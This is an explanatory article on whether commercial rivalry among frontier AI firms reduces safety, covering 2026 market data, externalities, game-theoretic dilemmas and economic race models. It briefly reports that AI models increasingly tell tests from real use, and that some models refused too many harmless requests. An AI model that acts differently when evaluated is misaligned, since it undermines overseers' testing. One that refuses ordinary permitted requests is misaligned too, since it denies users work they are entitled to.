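# Commercial races between AI firms and their effect on safety

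## Why rivalry might reduce safety: the claim and its parts

A commercial race in artificial intelligence is a contest between companies to build and sell the most capable AI systems before their rivals do. The competitors are frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Many people inside and outside these companies argue that the race makes AI less safe, because a firm that fears losing ground to a rival will release a model sooner, test it less and accept more risk. In the worst version, a race to the bottom, each firm reduces its safety effort because its rivals have done so or might, and all of them end up making less effort than they would have chosen together. Others reply that firms also compete to be the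 safest, and that one firm's better practice can push rivals to match it (a race to the top).

### The firms and what they compete for

In December 2026 three companies lead the market: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, which owns Grok, have a much smaller following, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the main developers in China. The competition for customers is close and changes quickly. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic leads among businesses and OpenAI among consumers, where Google is gaining. Anthropic's annualised revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on this measure by August 2026.

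The firms also need money, people and chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI cannot yet raise money from public investors in this way. Senior researchers move between the companies. The Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in June, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*. Google designs its own AI chips. Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document that Anthropic filed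 before selling shares. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this.

Any firm may hope for a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from developing or releasing something before its rivals. Some people expect the first firm to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can never catch up. That expectation raises the stakes beyond ordinary sales.

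### Three links between rivalry and harm

The claim that rivalry reduces safety joins three separate claims:

1. Rivalry speeds up release.
2. Speed displaces safety work.
3. Less safety work causes harm.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. For example, a firm might launch a month early to beat a competitor and still finish every test it had planned.

To show that rivalry speeds up release, an investigator would want records showing that managers moved a planned launch earlier because of a rival's announcement. Without such records, the investigator could check whether launches across the field cluster more than chance would produce. This is weaker evidence, because firms that buy the same generation of chips at about the same time may finish their models at about the same time without reacting to each other.

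To test the claim that speed displaces safety work, it is useful to measure days of pre-release testing, the staff and computing power assigned to safety, and whether the developer released a system card (a document reporting how it tested a model and what it found) with the model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, makes the standard argument for displacement. It explicitly assumes that money and effort spent on safety add less to the speed of development than they would elsewhere, though it allows that they may add something. A faster schedule may displace little safety work where testing runs alongside other work, or where a more reliable model is also easier to finish and sell. A test period can also be shorter because the firm has automated its tests.

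The step from less safety work to harm is the hardest to observe. Good evidence would be an incident that an omitted test would have caught, or a higher rate of harm from models whose developers tested them less. But skipping a test does no harm if the test would have missed the problem anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, found that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing can still change what the public receives. According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A run of harmless launches after shortened tests would not show that less testing is safe, since the gravest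 harms are rare and may not have happened yet.

### The missing comparison

For every part of this claim, the effect of rivalry is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same firm, in the same year and with the same model, would have acted without rivals. Comparing a company before and after a competitor appears mixes the competitor's effect with everything else that changed, including the power of the models and the demand for them. Comparing two companies does not help much, because both have rivals and they differ in money, management and beliefs about risk.

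A case from September 2026 shows how hard it is to separate rivalry from other causes. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to ease some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained that the models refused too many requests. Rivalry may have been the cause, since annoyed customers could move to OpenAI. But a company with no competitors would also want its customers to buy more, and the safeguards may have blocked harmless requests from the start. Spending on computing power raises a similar problem. A firm that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars needs revenue soon whether or not it has rivals, although it might not have committed so much without them.

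A firm without rivals would not necessarily be more careful. Competition lets customers punish an unsafe product by switching to another firm. Askell and colleagues accept that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market reasons to invest in safety, though some would remain. Without a comparison to firms that have no rivals, we therefore don't know whether rivalry reduces or increases safety, or by how much. The answer could also differ between a firm with a large lead and one with a competitor close behind.

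### Why a firm with no rival would still spend too little

Part of the problem would exist even if a firm had no competitors, because its actions can have externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on others. A car's brake failure, for example, can hurt pedestrians as well as the person who bought the car. Askell and colleagues give a comparable example from AI, in which a court buys software that predicts reoffending, and any bias in the software harms people accused of crimes.

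For example, suppose a model failure would cause $1 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $200 million through lawsuits and lost business. A first round of testing costs $10 million and lowers the chance of the failure by 10 percentage points. This saves society an expected $100 million, including $20 million for the developer, so the developer pays for it. A second round costs another $10 million and lowers the chance by 4 more points. It would save society an expected $40 million but the developer only $8 million, so the developer stops after one round even though a second would save society more than it costs.

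If the developer has a rival, each round of testing delays the launch by a few weeks, during which customers worth $15 million in profit go to the competitor. The first round then costs the developer $25 million for a benefit of $20 million, so the developer drops that one as well. Rivalry has made an existing shortfall in testing worse. In this example, a rule that made the developer bear the whole $1,000 million would fix both problems, because the two rounds would be worth $100 million and $40 million to it and would cost $25 million each.

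Askell and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also gain from being early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of a failure. This remedy is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost more than that. Such catastrophes are among the harms at issue with AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

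Chakravorti (2026), in the opinion piece *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harms to shareholders but leaves out harms to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform shareholders, so the omission is no sign of bad faith, but it does show which harms a firm has ordinary financial reasons to consider. Profit is not the only motive, however. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This does not establish how much that duty changes any particular launch.

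The *International AI Safety Report* discusses externalities and rivalry together as market failures. Bengio and colleagues write that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them, and that a firm which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long run. The report explains why the incentives work against safety, but it does not measure how much less safety work any firm has done as a result.

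### Two games with different remedies

How a firm responds to a rival depends on what it gains by cutting safety and what it expects the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. In both, firms A and B each choose to be careful or to cut safety. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each firm, with A's result first.

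The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners on safety. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 1, when they could each have had 3 by both being careful. This is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

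The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, differs in a single payoff. A firm that cuts safety while its rival is careful now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because being first is worth less, or because the firm that rushes bears more of the damage from an accident:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts safety** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm now does better by being careful if the other is careful, since 3 is more than 2. But a firm that expects its rival to cut still does better by cutting, since 1 is more than 0. There are two equilibria, one where both firms are careful and one where both cut, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. Care gives A an average of 3*p*, and cutting gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so care is better when *p* is above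 one half. If *p* is 40%, care averages 1.2 and cutting averages 1.4, so A cuts. If *p* is 60%, the averages are 1.8 and 1.6, so A is careful.

The two games therefore need different remedies. In the assurance game, A needs trust and information. A credible sign that B is testing its models, such as an outside inspection, can move A past the halfway point without penalizing anyone. The same sign doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because even if A is certain that B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting safety and only 3 by taking care. The firms need enforcement that changes the payoffs. With these numbers, any penalty greater than 1 for cutting safety is enough, because care then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Enforcement would also work in the assurance game. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game,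 or stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

It is unsettled whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and their behaviour alone may not reveal which. Two firms that both cut safety might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they might be in an assurance game and distrust each other. Much depends on how much a firm gains by beating a careful rival. If the first firm to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, the gain is huge and the prisoner's dilemma fits better. If latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, as they have in many industries, the gain is smaller. Askell and colleagues assume a first-mover advantage in AI for pessimistic scenarios but do not forecast that it will exist. Real firms also compete repeatedly, so the prospect of retaliation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. They also choose among many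 degrees of care and may cut safety without realising it.

Neither table includes the public. Even when both firms are careful, they may take only as much care as their own share of the harm justifies, so an agreement that satisfies them could still leave too little testing. Rivalry over price and quality helps customers, so ending competition altogether would be a poor solution. Firms could instead agree on a minimum safety standard and keep competing on everything else.

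Economic models and laboratory experiments can compare behaviour with and without competition, but only in simplified settings. Evidence of how AI companies themselves behave comes from release dates, the chatbot launches of 2023, insiders' reports, leaders' statements and written safety policies. Attempts by rivals to slow down together, and the record of other industries, help test how far that behaviour depends on competition.

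## Economic models of patent and research races

Economists were modelling research races decades before companies began competing over AI. They mostly modelled patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and the law gives the reward to the first to finish. These models are relevant to the first part of the claim about AI, that rivalry speeds firms up. In most of them it does, but how much it does so and for which firms depend on details such as when the firms pay for their research and whether they can see each other's progress.

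### Paying for a better chance of winning

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which several identical firms each make one payment for research at the start. The size of the payment determines the firm's hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. For instance, a firm working alone with a hazard rate of 2 per year would wait six months on average. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, and a firm with twice its rival's hazard rate is twice as likely to win.

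Loury found that when more firms compete, each one spends less because its chance of winning is lower. The chance that some firm makes the discovery at any given time still rises, so the discovery comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay for research year by year and stop when one of them wins. More rivals then shorten the time each firm has to pay, so each firm works at a faster rate.

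Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a model similar to Loury's in 1980. According to Vickers's 1985 Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, they assumed that each firm is too small to notice its own effect on the field's total effort. Each firm then works at the rate a social planner would choose for a single laboratory, so any excess research effort comes from having too many firms.

In Loury's model, firms take account of their own effect on total investment. He showed that each still invests more than is best for society, even if the prize equals the full social value of the invention. When one firm speeds up, it makes its rivals less likely to win, and it ignores this externality when choosing how much to invest. The result still holds under Lee and Wilde's change in the timing of costs.

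### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the discount rate is 10% a year. As in Lee and Wilde's version, a firm that chooses a hazard rate *h* pays *h*² per year until someone wins. Let *H* be the total hazard rate of all the firms.

The chance that the race is still going after *t* years is e^(−*Ht*), and discounting multiplies money at that date by e^(−0.1*t*). While the race lasts, the firm expects to win 10*h* a year and pays *h*². Adding this up over all future dates gives the firm's payoff:

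(10*h* − *h*²) / (0.1 + *H*)

Raising *h* increases the top of this fraction at the rate 10 − 2*h* and the bottom at the rate 1. The firm should therefore raise *h* until 10 − 2*h* equals the payoff.

- For a firm alone, *H* = *h*. The condition becomes *h*² + 0.2*h* − 1 = 0, which gives *h* ≈ 0.905.
- For two rivals, each takes the other's choice as given, and in equilibrium they choose the same rate, so *H* = 2*h*. The condition becomes 3*h*² − 9.8*h* − 1 = 0, which gives *h* ≈ 3.37.
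- Two firms that maximise their joint profit choose *h* to make 2(10*h* − *h*²) / (0.1 + 2*h*) as large as possible. This requires 2*h*² + 0.2*h* − 1 = 0, which gives *h* ≈ 0.66.

| | Hazard rate per firm | Average wait for the discovery | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.905 | 13 months | 8.19 |
| Two rivals | 3.37 | 54 days | 6.54 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 0.66 | 9 months | 8.68 |

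The rivals work about five times as fast as they would if they cooperated, and since cost rises with the square of speed, they spend about 26 times as much per year. Earlier discovery raises the discounted value of the prize by only 0.56, but it raises the discounted cost of research by 2.70.

The firms cannot simply stay at the cooperative rate of 0.66, because either one gains by speeding up while the other does not. If one firm raises its rate by 0.1, its own payoff rises by about 0.28 and its rival's falls by about 0.29, so the pair as a whole gains nothing. If its rival stayed at 0.66, the firm would do best to raise its rate to 2.10, which would lift its payoff from 4.34 to 5.80 and cut the rival's to 2.15. If the only possible rates were 0.66 and 3.37, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

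The condition 10 − 2*h* = payoff also explains why a firm works faster when it has a rival. Winning brings in 10 but ends the race, so the winner gives up the payoff it expected from continuing. For a lone firm that payoff is 8.19, so it gains little by finishing sooner. For a firm with one rival it is only 3.27, so finishing sooner gains it more. With a third competitor, each firm's rate rises again, to 4.01, but its expected total spending falls from 1.66 to 1.33 because the race ends sooner.

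"Overspending" here means spending more than the firms would choose together. Customers may gain from an early discovery in ways that the prize leaves out. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that markets are likely to invest too little in invention, since it is risky and inventors cannot charge everyone who benefits from what they learn. This would offset some or all of the overspending Loury described, depending on the size of the uncaptured benefit. In the worked example, the rivals' speed would be best for society only if the invention were worth about 233 to society, or 23 times what the winner earns. The threshold is this high because, at a 10% discount rate, a delay of a few months reduces the invention's value very little.

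### Races in which firms can see each other's progress

In all these models, a firm that has spent years on the problem is no closer to success than one that has just started. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that such a contest is hardly a race, because nobody can pull ahead. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate grows with its experience, the prize is big enough to support one firm but not two, and even the smallest head start is enough to preempt a rival. Suppose firm A starts a day before firm B. If both carry on, A will be the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit even against an active rival, and from then on it will never quit. B can foresee that it will have to give up by that time, so it drops out at once rather than spend money trying to outlast A.

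This result holds only if B, the firm behind, has no way of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled two ways it could. If the research has two stages, B may get lucky in the first and leapfrog A. B may also catch up if A learns about B's work only after a delay. In the version with delay, each firm can move one or two steps in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. When the finish is near enough, level firms both take double steps. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes double steps and sometimes quits. A firm two steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to single steps. A larger prize makes level firms take double steps for longer.

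Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied races without luck. They found that the eventual winner often acts exactly as if it had no rival, and that rivalry otherwise changes its behaviour only in the first stage. A firm that is not closest to the finish can still be in this position if it values the prize more than its rival does, is more patient or makes progress at lower cost.

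Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck to the race and found that the firm behind stays in. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. But Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of theory and evidence on competition and innovation, describes simulations by Doraszelski in which the follower often works harder. Past research keeps raising a firm's chance of success in these simulations, so the leader can rely on what it already knows and work less.

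### Preemption when the technology already exists

A company with a finished model must still decide when to release it. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied this kind of choice for two firms that could adopt a new technology now or wait.

Suppose two firms are developing a product that improves with each month of work. In this invented example, launching first earns 4 in March, 5 in April, 6 in May and 7 in June, while launching second always earns 4. Each firm would like to launch first in June, but its rival would rather launch in May and earn 6 than come second, so the first firm has to consider April, and so on. The undercutting stops only around March, when launching first earns no more than launching second. By then, the threat of preemption has eliminated everything the leader could have gained by waiting. Fudenberg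 and Tirole showed that such a threat equalises the two firms' profits, though the result does not generally hold in markets with more firms. They also showed that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together, which is the best symmetric outcome for them.

### Whether the established firm or the newcomer pushes harder

Arrow argued that a secure monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a firm in a competitive industry, because its new profits partly replace its old ones. Economists now call this the replacement effect. If a monopolist earns 60 from its old product and would earn 100 from a new one that makes the old one worthless, it gains 40 by innovating, while a newcomer would gain 100.

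Gilbert and Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist could lose the new product to a newcomer. Suppose the old product remains a decent substitute, so that if the newcomer gets the new one, competition leaves the newcomer with a profit of 45 and the old monopolist with 35. The monopolist would earn 100 by getting the new product first, so it would pay up to 65 to do so, while the newcomer would pay at most 45. As Gilbert explains in his survey, this argument depends on the assumption that whoever spends most is certain to win. Reinganum showed in 1983 that when discovery is uncertain and the new product would wipe out the old one, the established firm again invests less, because it keeps earning the old profits until the discovery is made. The newcomer therefore tends to invest more in inventions that make the old product obsolete, while the established firm may invest more when the old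 and new products can be sold side by side.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found an inverted-U relationship between competition and patenting in data on British firms, with patenting highest at middling levels of competition. The paper explains this by the gap between firms. If two firms are level, tougher competition shrinks the profit from staying level, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that is well behind tries less hard, because tougher competition would reduce the reward for catching up.

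Gilbert notes that few models in which firms only seek profit produce such a peak. Schmidt's model produces one by assuming that managers fear bankruptcy. Competition makes them work harder to keep their jobs, but it also reduces each firm's sales, so the firm gains less from lowering its production costs. Gilbert also mentions managers who overspend on new technology because they enjoy it. Competition would restrain them. This seems relevant to AI companies, whose founders often wanted to build AGI before there was any market for it.

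### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

A model with a single prize for the first to finish fits AI only if the first firm to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage. The present market offers a series of smaller prizes, and one firm has already overtaken another in revenue. But in Vickers's model of a series of races, intense competition for customers tended to make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition let firms take turns in the lead. Whether AI leads tend to last is an empirical question, and the answer affects how to assess what company leaders say about being first.

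Patents matter little in this contest compared with speed, secrecy and computing power. Arrow observed that using information productively reveals part of it, and that staff who change employers spread it further. Both happen in AI. Imitation weakens the incentive to race. If the total prize in the worked example stays at 10 but the winner gets 7 and the imitator 3, each firm's equilibrium hazard rate falls from 3.37 to 1.43, still more than double the cooperative rate of 0.66. The overspending disappears at a split of about 5.7 to 4.3. If the shares are closer than that, each firm spends too little and leaves the work to the other. AI companies' incentive to race therefore depends heavily on how much a close follower can earn.

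AI companies also have no visible finish line, and they see only part of each other's progress. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that AI firms have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Hidden progress makes it harder for a small lead to drive rivals out, because a follower can catch up before the leader responds (Fudenberg et al., 1983). But a firm that cannot see its rival's progress may still fear being beaten to a launch, since it cannot rule out a release next week.

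Loury's finding that too many firms join the race assumes free entry, so it has little bearing on AI, where the cost of computing power leaves room for only a few competitors. How firms pay that cost also matters to the disagreement between Loury and Lee and Wilde over how an extra rival affects each firm's effort. A long contract for computing power resembles Loury's upfront payment, which a firm owes however the race goes, while salaries and short chip rentals are closer to Lee and Wilde's yearly cost. Vickers tried to combine the two kinds of cost in one model and found that, even with simplifying assumptions, an extra rival could raise or lower each firm's effort. The theory therefore does not establish whether another well-funded AI company would make the existing ones work faster or slower.

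The prediction that laggards quit fits AI badly so far. Meta and SpaceX have stayed in the contest from well behind, as one would expect if luck, hidden progress and new rounds of competition give them a chance to leapfrog. The prediction that firms spend more than would maximize their joint profit is more robust. It holds whether firms pay at the start or as they go, and even with a moderate amount of imitation. In several models that include luck, firms push hardest when they are nearly level, although Doraszelski's simulations are an exception. Preemption is probably the most useful result for release dates, because it can occur even without a race to a single discovery. It requires only that launching before a rival be worth clearly more than launching after, and that each firm be able to move its date.

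None of these models contains a safety choice. The hazard rate in them is the rate of success, and a firm can raise it only by spending more, not by skipping tests. Racing wastes the firms' resources and brings the invention to customers sooner, but it injures no one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) distinguish their model in *Racing to Ruin* from these older ones because each advance in theirs adds to the risk of a disaster that ends every firm's profits. To connect speed with harm, a model has to let firms trade safety for speed or make progress itself dangerous.

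## Models in which firms trade safety for speed

The simplest way to model safety in a race is to subtract it from speed, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did in 2013. Economists later changed what firms choose, what they know and who suffers from a disaster. The five models below all contain some form of race to the bottom, but they differ in what causes it and what would stop it.

### Capability minus safety

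*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' safety levels do not affect these probabilities.

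A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − *D*, which would give it a payoff of just under *s* − *D*. By staying behind it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

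(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (*D*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it had chosen 0.6, the second team could have overtaken it with a safety level just under 0.4, raising the second team's payoff from 0.3 to almost 0.4. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would make the leader completely safe. If neither team had a lead, both would take no precautions.

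This result suggests that policy could make the race safer by reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the teams value those causes as much as winning, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The rule has to bind a company that has just become extremely powerful, and Bova and colleagues accept that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

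Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, must choose one safety level for every situation. Usually the gap between the teams is too wide for a small cut in safety to change the winner, so the team gains little by cutting. Teams that know they are nearly level know that a small cut would decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety and a strong one does not, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer than public knowledge.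 The second row of the table shows the exception, which arises when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

The model measures capability and safety in the same units, so each added unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Nobody knows how much safety work slows the development of real AI systems, or whether the ratio is constant, and some safety work may not slow it at all. The formula *D*/*e* therefore gives a reason to expect close races to be more dangerous than lopsided ones, but it cannot predict how dangerous any actual race is.

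### Developers who imitate success

The teams in that model work out their best choice in advance. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead simulated 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Each race takes many rounds. A developer can be SAFE, which takes money and time, or UNSAFE, which makes it *s* times as fast but brings a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers are conditionally safe: they start out SAFE and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

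When the final prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, the results depend only on *s* and *p*. Two SAFE developers finish together and split the prize, and the amount each earns per round is set to 1. Two UNSAFE developers each earn *s*(1 − *p*) on average, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. An UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one earns 2*s*(1 − *p*), because it takes the whole prize, and the SAFE developer earns nothing.

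Suppose cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The outcome then depends on the risk:

- **Below 33%**, two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE ones, and UNSAFE behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and conclude that enforcing safety there would do harm.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, the developers would earn more if all were SAFE, but UNSAFE behaviour still spreads. Regulation helps in this dilemma zone.
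- **Above 78%**, SAFE behaviour spreads without any regulation.

The general boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Both games introduced earlier fall in the dilemma zone. At a risk of 60%, an UNSAFE developer earns 1.2 against a SAFE one and 0.6 against another UNSAFE one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, those payoffs fall to 0.9 and 0.45, and the game becomes an assurance game, because a developer facing a SAFE opponent does better by being SAFE too. But against an opponent equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE, UNSAFE averages 0.675 and SAFE only 0.5, so imitation still leads the population to the worse outcome.

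When the final prize is far away, income from each round matters more than winning, and safety rules can be too strict. Han and colleagues studied a case in which two developers share a market worth 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1. SAFE developers keep 1 each, and UNSAFE ones keep 2 until a setback. If nobody detects unsafe work, being UNSAFE pays better on average up to a risk of 50%, but conditionally safe developers can compete with UNSAFE ones once the risk reaches 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the population can therefore end up more cautious than is good for it.

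The argument for not regulating the innovation zone is weakest in its definition of social welfare, which Han and colleagues measure by the developers' average payoff. In an extension, a setback also harms the UNSAFE developer's competitor, but no version counts harm to the public. If a setback injured customers or bystanders, society would want SAFE behaviour at risks below 33%, and the zone in which regulation helps would be larger.

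*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same developers on networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. Arranging them on a regular grid changed almost nothing. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, UNSAFE behaviour became much rarer and the need for regulation fell. This finding is probably not very reassuring about frontier AI, because the handful of companies in that field all compete with one another.

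### One budget for speed and safety

A company has a limited number of engineers and chips to divide between moving faster and making its systems safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance that AGI ends in what they call doom.

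Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Each firm has more rivals to beat, so it puts a larger share of its budget into speed. The industry then spends more on speed and less on safety.

With enough firms, the risk becomes so high that reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to the firm that does it, yet the firms still race. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI brings the winner 100 if all goes well, that the chance of doom is 40%, and that every firm loses 200 if doom occurs. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But a firm that drops out while a rival wins can expect −80, because it faces the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. Trying to win is better than dropping out, although every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy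 (2026), Dziuda said that firms would still race "because other firms are racing."

In this example, winning is better than losing by 60 whether the loss from doom is 200 or 2,000, so the size of that loss does not affect the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the timing of AGI, arguing that the size of the risk does not deter players from racing because the risk enters every player's payoff. The loss cancels out completely only if the chance of doom is the same whoever wins. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can lower that chance by spending more on safety, so a worse disaster can still give it a reason to be careful.

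The model could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds their rivals too. But leaders who expected large profits and did not believe their own warnings could behave the same way, so the behaviour alone does not confirm the model.

The result about fragmentation assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. That assumption fits a merger of two existing companies or the breakup of one, but it fits entry into AI poorly, since a newcomer such as SpaceX brings its own money and chips. Whether a newcomer makes the race more dangerous depends on how it divides those resources and how its rivals respond.

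### When to release a product that may be unsafe

These three models are about which firm finishes first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a decision that AI companies face much more often, whether to release a finished product now or test it for longer. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. In the first period, a firm can either release its product, which reveals whether it is safe, or hold it for beta testing, which may miss a problem. In the second period, it can release a product it held or withdraw one that proved unsafe. If only one firm releases in the first period, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival releases later.

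Suppose a safe product earns a total of 1 per period for the firms selling it, while an unsafe one costs them a total of 5. The chance that it is unsafe is 20%, the two products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and testing always finds the truth. A firm that releases alone at once can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period. If both release, they share this loss. Adding the second period gives the payoffs below, in numbers invented for this illustration:

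| Early releaser's later market share | Payoffs if the rival waits | Payoffs if the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Release 0.28, wait 0.40 | Release 0.30, wait 0.32 | Both wait |
| 70% | Release 0.36, wait 0.40 | Release 0.30, wait 0.24 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | Release 0.44, wait 0.40 | Release 0.30, wait 0.16 | Both release |

In every row, the firms would do best if both waited, since each would get 0.40, compared with 0.30 if both released. With a share of 80%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each firm releases early whatever the other does, which leads to a race to the bottom. With 70%, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call the case driven by fear of missing out. This is an assurance game, so credible news that the rival is still testing would make a firm wait.

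Choi and colleagues found that a race to the bottom becomes more likely when the two products are more alike. Releasing early pays off mainly when both products turn out to be safe, because otherwise the early firm has no rival to take customers from. Similar products are more likely to both be safe, so firms with similar products have more reason to release early. This result is relevant to AI companies because they use similar methods and data.

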